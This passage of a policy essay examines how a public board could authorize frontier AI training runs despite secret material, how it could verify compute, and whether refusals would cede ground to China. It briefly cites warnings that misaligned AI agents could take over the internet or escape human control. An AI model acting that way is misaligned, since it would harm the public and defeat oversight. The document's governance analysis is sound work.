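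In nuclear hearings, intervenors can see sensitive material under a protective order. Someone who wants to dispute a plant's security plan has to show a need for the information, pass a background check and promise in writing not to reveal it. Opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant in California gained access to parts of its security plan this way in 1980. An appeal board heard the dispute behind closed doors and found the plan adequate. But when a local group later asked for a closed hearing on terrorist attacks against the plant's spent fuel, the commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. An AI statute would have to make access a right, because otherwise the AI board could exclude critics whenever it wanted.

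### Secret chapters and special advocates

An impact statement can have secret chapters, but the leading case, *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), shows that they may be of little use to outsiders. Campaigners wanted the Navy to publish a statement on new bunkers at Pearl Harbor that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy refuses to confirm or deny where it keeps such weapons. An appeals court told it to write a hypothetical statement that assumed the weapons would be stored there.

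The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The Navy might have to study the risks for its own use, but it did not have to publish a classified study. The Court added that judges could not determine whether the Navy had complied with the law, because any plan to store the weapons was itself secret. The campaigners would therefore never have found out whether the Navy had studied the risks, or how carefully.

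Training runs should be an easier case, since the application would be public and only parts of the file would be secret. Federal judges can already read withheld records in private when someone sues for their release. An AI statute could require a judge to do the same with the secret parts of the file.

Britain has used special advocates since 1997, at first in immigration cases that depend on secret intelligence. A special advocate is a lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for a person who may not see it. After reading it, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with that person. Lord Bingham, a senior judge, likened the task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates. It dropped some of the orders rather than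 reveal more.

The handicap would matter less for a training run. A suspect's advocate may need facts that only the suspect knows, such as where he was on a certain night, but an advocate for the public would not depend on one person's knowledge. People could also tell the advocate their concerns before the advocate reads the secret material, for instance in comments on a draft impact statement.

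### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, has the longest American record of deciding secret applications one at a time. Its judges rule on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists, and they usually hear only from the government. Through 2012 they refused 11 of about 33,900 applications.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is less of a rubber stamp than its approval rate suggests, because the rate doesn't show which applications the government rewrote after the judges or their staff objected. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that the court's questions or orders had led to substantive changes in about 24 percent of applications over three months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also does much of its work before a formal decision, but it publishes most of its exchanges with applicants,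 so outsiders can see what that work achieved.

Since 2015 the court has had a list of outside advisers, mostly lawyers with clearances, who can argue against the government. Judges normally have to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2017 the court refused 26 of 1,614 applications (1.6 percent) outright, refused parts of another 50, and modified 391. The advisers account for little of this rise, because they appear in few cases and the newer figures count refusals more broadly.

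A 2018 case offers better evidence that the advisers can influence a ruling. They argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information on Americans were unlawful. The judge largely agreed, an appeal court upheld the main point, and the FBI had to change its rules.

In its best-known failure, the court heard from no adviser before approving four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Judges can hardly notice what an applicant has left out if nobody else knows the facts. An AI company would have the same advantage over a board, so the law should provide someone to argue against the company in every case, rather than let the board decide when it wants one.

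### Matching the devices to the procedures

A licensing board can use most of these methods. Its staff can hold clearances, intervenors can work under protective orders, and a special advocate can read material that the intervenors may not see. An impact review works best as a public statement with secret chapters that a judge can inspect. An assembly could rely on its 15 readers, and the advocate could tell them what to look for.

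None of this works for a referendum, because nobody can share a secret with 150 million voters. They would have to decide from the public file, perhaps with a note from the assembly members who read the secret part on whether it gave them reason to doubt the public file. A referendum is therefore better suited to a broad question, such as whether to allow runs above a certain size, than to approving a run when the decision depends on a secret test result.

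### Does secrecy rule out public authorization?

A sceptic could go further and argue that the public can never authorize a training run, because people cannot authorize something without knowing the facts, and telling them the facts about frontier training is unsafe.

The argument treats the file as a single thing to publish or withhold. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that a democracy can keep some things secret if it decides openly what to keep secret and why. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) would let officials classify specific technical findings from a release review, but not the review's existence, length or outcome. De Mooy notes that export controls have worked like this for decades. The government keeps its assessment methods secret but publishes thresholds, such as the length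 of an encryption key, so that companies know which rules apply to them.

The public could also see summaries of test results. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, published reports on its model reviews until administration officials told it to pause, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) at the end of June urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. For the example run, a summary might report that three teams attacked the company's systems for 20 days, that one team copied 2 percent of the current model's weights, and that the same attack failed after the company fixed the flaw. Such a summary would be useful to voters while revealing very little to a thief.

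It can be hard to publish conclusions while keeping the methods secret. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two journals leave the methods out of papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. It withdrew the advice three months later, partly because nobody had a workable way to get the methods to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Publishing only the conclusions can also do harm. Now that two companies have announced weaknesses in current cryptography, researchers in other countries know that such weaknesses are worth looking for.

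The harder objection is that the public would have to trust whoever wrote the summary. The cryptography findings show why that is a problem. On 2 December the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in stating that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

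Both descriptions may be accurate, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But a voter who had read only one would have judged the danger very differently from a voter who had read only the other. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies and the administration coordinated and issued the clarifications on 5 December, and they had the most to gain from a calm reaction.

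The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting what AI systems produce on "institutional faith" when the stakes are high. If parts of a file stay secret, readers have to take something on faith, but they need not trust a single author. The company, the board's staff and the public's advocate could each read the whole file and attach a dissent to the summary. A judge could apply a version of the rule from spy trials and allow a summary only if it left readers substantially as able to judge the run as the full file would. The secret parts could become public after, say, three years unless a judge extended the period, so anyone who wrote a misleading summary would expect to be caught.

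Sometimes the decisive fact still cannot go into any summary. Suppose the company's current model had found a way to break the encryption that banks use. If the board refused the example run for that reason, the company would know why and could challenge the refusal in a closed court. But if the board approved the run anyway, nobody outside would know there was anything to challenge. Secrecy therefore threatens public control more when a board approves a run than when it refuses one. A law could forbid the board to approve a run while withholding a fact that weighed heavily against it, and let the public's advocate sue to enforce the ban. The company would then have to wait until the banks had changed their encryption and officials could safely publish the finding.

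## Whether an approval or refusal would change anything

Even after reading all the secret material about the example run and deliberating for months, a board would make no difference if the company had already got what it wanted before the hearing, or if a rival abroad trained a similar model soon after a refusal.

### Five tests of a decision

A decision on a training run matters only if refusal is possible, evidence could alter the outcome, the decision binds the company, someone would notice a breach, and an approval lapses when the run changes.

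A board's ability to refuse a training run depends on more than the statute. A board funded by fees on approved runs has a reason never to refuse one. A past refusal is the clearest proof that a body can refuse, although some regulators exert their influence mostly by attaching conditions to approvals or leading applicants to withdraw.

Before the hearing, each member could write down which finding would change their vote. If no finding would change anyone's vote, the hearing can't affect the decision.

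To be binding, a decision needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from ignoring it. Suppose a forbidden run is worth $5 billion to the company and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion for the run to lose money on average. Prison terms, or a power to switch off the chips, would probably deter the company more.

A limit on operations would not cover every change to a run. If the company's engineers find a method that makes each operation twice as productive, the count stays at 3×10^27 but the model may be far more capable than the one the board considered. The permit should therefore also lapse if the loss falls well below the forecast.

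### What a review is worth

A procedure could pass all five tests and still do more harm than good. A rough formula shows what its value depends on:

- p is the chance that a proposed run is dangerous.
- s is the chance that the procedure refuses a dangerous run, and f is the chance that it refuses a safe one.
- H is the harm from a dangerous run, and B is the benefit of a safe one.
- L is the share of refused runs that happen elsewhere anyway.
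- D is the cost of delay.

If dangerous runs bring no benefit, the average gain per application, compared with having no review, is

gain = (1 − L) × [p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·B] − D.

The first product in the brackets is the harm that refusals prevent, and the second is the benefit they forgo. The factor (1 − L) reduces both, because a refusal that only moves a run elsewhere changes neither its harm nor its benefit.

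Suppose 2 percent of runs are dangerous, a dangerous run does $400 billion of damage, and a safe run is worth $10 billion. These figures are invented, but the damage is on the scale Amodei has warned about. He thinks a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

| Procedure | s | f | L | Gain in $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
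| Careful review | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.02 − D |
| Careful review, but most refused runs move | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.21 − D |
| Refusals at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.18 − D |
| No refusals | 0 | 0 | Any | −D |

The careful review prevents $4 billion of harm per application and sacrifices $0.98 billion of benefit, a net gain of about $3 billion. That exceeds the cost of leaving the example run's chips idle for 90 days, which is about $2.3 billion. If 60 percent of refused runs move elsewhere, the net gain falls to about $1.2 billion, less than the cost of 90 idle days. The review would still be worthwhile if the company applied early or used the chips for other work while it waited.

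On these figures, random refusals lose money because the average run's expected benefit of $9.8 billion exceeds its expected harm of $8 billion. If a dangerous run did more than $490 billion of damage, the expected harm would exceed the expected benefit, and even random refusals would help. People who want to ban frontier training and people who want to review it may therefore disagree mainly about H and p.

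The careful review does better because it uses evidence about each run. On these figures, the board should refuse a run whenever its chance of being dangerous exceeds B/(B + H), or about 2.4 percent. Suppose a warning sign appears in half of dangerous runs and a tenth of safe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would appear in 10 of the 20 dangerous runs and 98 of the 980 safe ones. A run with the sign would therefore have about a 9 percent chance (10 in 108) of being dangerous, and the board should refuse it. But 98 of the 108 refused runs would have been safe, so a board that did its job well would look overcautious.

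The formula leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of a review led companies to fix a quarter of their dangerous runs before applying, p would fall to 1.5 percent. That would be worth about $2 billion per application even if the board never refused one, but companies would be unlikely to make those fixes unless they thought the board might refuse.

The formula also counts all delay as a cost. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time even when AI systems do most of it, so a delay can itself have some value. No dollar figure expresses the value of giving people a say in a risk they must bear.

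Another omitted factor would strengthen the case against refusal. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the objection that a slowdown mostly restrains the more careful developers and lets reckless ones get ahead. A run that would have been safe in America could then become dangerous elsewhere. With L at 0.6, the careful review would do more harm than good if more than about 5 percent of the safe runs that moved became dangerous.

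### Checking declared runs

A company that declares a run can still lie about its size. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking whether the number of operations calculated from the model's size and training data matches the number calculated from the chips and running time. Suppose the example run trains a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives 3×10^27, which matches the figure from the chips and running time. If the company admitted to only 50 trillion tokens, the first figure would fall by half, and inspectors would ask the company to account for the other 50 days of chip use.

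The company could answer that its chips had been running inefficiently. Inspectors would then need to check the training itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The company would keep the matching checkpoints and training data, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether each led from one checkpoint to the next. Rerunning 1 percent of the example run's pretraining would cost about $25 million. The method also requires trustworthy chips and a secure place for inspectors to handle the weights.

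Inspectors who work inside the company could notice things that the calculations miss. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its training processes as well as its finished models. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and OpenAI made the same promise. But as Landemore and Tang object, a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk limits. A permit law could have the board appoint the evaluators and set the limits.

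### Finding undeclared runs

Finding an undeclared run is harder. Erben and colleagues mention monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. They also note that companies that rent out chips might be able to check how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's secrets.

The example run would be hard to hide because it draws about 525 megawatts. A run of 10^26 operations would need only about 12,000 such chips for 100 days and draw about 17 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre.

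Inspectors who know where a company's chips are can check a random sample. If a hidden run used 5 percent of the chips, checking 90 would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one involved in the run. Sampling can't detect a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so a regulator would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

Whistleblowers would help expose illegal training runs. If 200 employees know about such a run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent. The true figure could be lower because colleagues influence each other, but a law could raise it by rewarding whistleblowers and protecting them from dismissal.

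An American board could do little of this in China. Amodei likens a limit on the speed of AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while letting each country keep its deterrent. The first of those treaties relied on satellites to count missile silos. Satellite images can reveal large data centres but not what the chips inside are computing, so a similar treaty for AI would require inspectors on the ground or chips that report their own activity.

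### Would a refusal hand the lead to China?

Opponents of refusing a run often say that China would take the lead. As applied to the example run, the argument goes like this:

1. If the United States refuses the run, a Chinese developer will soon train a similar model.
2. China will then lead in AI.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk from the run.
4. The United States cannot prevent this by agreement with China.
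5. So it should not refuse the run.

The first premise is doubtful for a run of this size. In November 2026 the analyst Wei Sun told Bloomberg that American chip controls were delaying Chinese model development. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* adds that Tencent had delayed its next model and that Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, though it wants stricter export controls and so has an interest in how people see that lead.

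China has little wish to slow down voluntarily. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of its national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Better algorithms will also make up for some of the chips China lacks. If they keep halving the necessary computation every nine months, then in two and a half years an equivalent model will need only a tenth of the example run's operations. A refusal could therefore delay China from getting such a model but probably not prevent it.

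Approving the example run could also help China, because its spies could steal the finished model. If the company's security is poor, the board may protect the American lead more by refusing the run than by approving it.

After one refusal, other American companies could still apply, and the refused company could return with better security, so the refusal would not be the national halt that the second premise assumes. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei argues democracies have room to slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead for safety. On that view, the limit applies to the total delay. If the lead were eight months, one three-month delay would leave five months, but three such delays in a row would use it up.

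Bauschard also notes that one country could have the best AI model while another leads in robots, factories and engineers. A somewhat better model does not by itself produce a fleet of drones, so a short Chinese lead on AI benchmarks would not necessarily become military dominance.

Amodei defends the third premise. He thinks Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they avoided those dangers, could let China dominate democracies militarily. Chinese dominance is a serious worry if the model is one its owner can control. But if the example run produced a model nobody could control, Americans would gain nothing from training it first. Bauschard thinks it is inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control while assuming it will obey whichever government builds it. He adds that a very large American lead could provoke China to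 act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The fourth premise had its most public test in September 2026. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps to slow progress: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its development.

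Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. A permit law would largely remove the legal risk, because competition law does not punish companies for obeying a limit set by Congress. Nor would any American company fall behind another by slowing down alone.

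The American and Chinese governments both responded coldly to the idea of an AI slowdown. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Amodei had made agreement harder by also asking Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who saw the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China.

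Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping did agree to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither measure limits anyone's training runs, though the incident channel is a natural place to begin talking about inspections.

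Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He would consider joint testing before release harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

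### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think the fourth premise misdescribes the race. They compare AI to Rousseau's stag hunt rather than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but he chases a hare if he doubts that the others will keep to the plan.

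Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a country believes its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so holding back is better when q is more than two-thirds. Each country therefore needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but neither has to be forced to stop.

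If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of q, so the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and assurance alone would not help. The argument therefore depends on whether each government values a shared slowdown more than a lead. Landemore and Tang reason that it should, since a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is plausible if the danger is as great as they think, but neither government acts as though it agrees. Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted by Qi, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

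China may also have less to gain from a mutual slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. If a slowdown that froze the American lead were worth less to China than racing, China would do better to race even if it trusted the United States completely. An agreement would have to offer China more, such as access to safe models or a chance to catch up.

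Public decisions on training runs could provide some of the assurance that a stag hunt requires. If a board refused the example run and published its reasons, Beijing would have better evidence of American restraint than a chief executive's promise. Landemore and Tang add that each side needs a witness the other trusts, and Beijing could hardly trust an American board in that role.

A refusal could also include a safeguard in case assurance fails. The board might refuse the example run for six months and promise a quick new hearing if credible evidence emerged of a similar run in China. This would limit what the United States could lose by going first. But the company would have a reason to exaggerate reports of Chinese progress, so an independent agency should judge them.

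### Approval as cover

Even without a foreign rival, a company might seek approval only to make its decision look like the public's. One sign of this is that it has already committed to the run. In 1996 the federal fisheries agency agreed in writing to support the Makah tribe's plan to hunt grey whales off Washington State, and only then studied the environmental effects. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the study had come too late to be objective and ordered a new one. For the example run, a board should ask whether the company has already announced a launch date or sold advance access to the model.

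If every condition in a permit repeats something the company offered in its application, the review may have changed nothing. The company may instead have prepared well, so one such permit proves little, but 20 in a row would be hard to explain by good preparation alone.

Abiri's objection that fair procedures cannot justify a company's power also applies to the evaluators promised in September. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. If the company behind the example run chose its own evaluators, it could argue that their presence meant it didn't need anyone's permission.

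Public bodies can also make decisions look more legitimate than they are. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam examine online participation under President Obama and in Singapore. They warn that large numbers of people can take part without influencing anything unless an institution has committed to using the results.

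Approval sometimes protects a company from lawsuits as well as bad publicity. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. If a permit gave an AI company similar protection, victims of the example run could be worse off than if nobody had reviewed it, so a statute should state that a permit is no defence against a lawsuit.

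### Do losers accept the result?

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested one way to strengthen it in an experiment with 181 online workers. An AI interviewer asked some participants about their lives and their views on work policies, such as the minimum wage. Some participants also used a visual display that let them hear other people describe their experiences. All participants then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

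People who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. They also found people on the other side more reasonable, but were not consistently more willing to engage with them. The experiment is encouraging, but nobody's wages or safety depended on the result. The gains also came from hearing other people, which is different from having a say.

Older research on fair procedures, which Abiri draws on, found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when officials explain them and treat everyone with respect. After a large number of experiments, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that fair procedures help, but that whether people like the outcome matters far more. A respectful hearing is therefore unlikely to change the minds of people who believe that the example run could kill their children.

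But the losing side can comply with a decision it dislikes. The company's compliance matters most after a refusal, because an aggrieved company might look for another country to host the run. If a fair hearing and clear reasons reduced the share of refused runs that moved elsewhere from 60 to 40 percent, the careful review in the table would produce a gain of $1.81 billion per application instead of $1.21 billion, before subtracting the cost of delay.
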